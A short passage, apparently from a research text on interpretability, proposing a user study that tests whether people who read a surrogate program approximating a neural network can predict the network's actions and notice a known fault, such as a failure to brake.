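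A study of surrogate programs should ask people who have read the program to predict the network's actions, including in states where the program is wrong, and compare their predictions with those of people who have only watched the network act. If the program will replace the network, people need to be able to find its faults. Researchers could test this by giving people a program with a known fault, such as P's failure to brake at speed 5 with five units of road left, and counting how many notice it.
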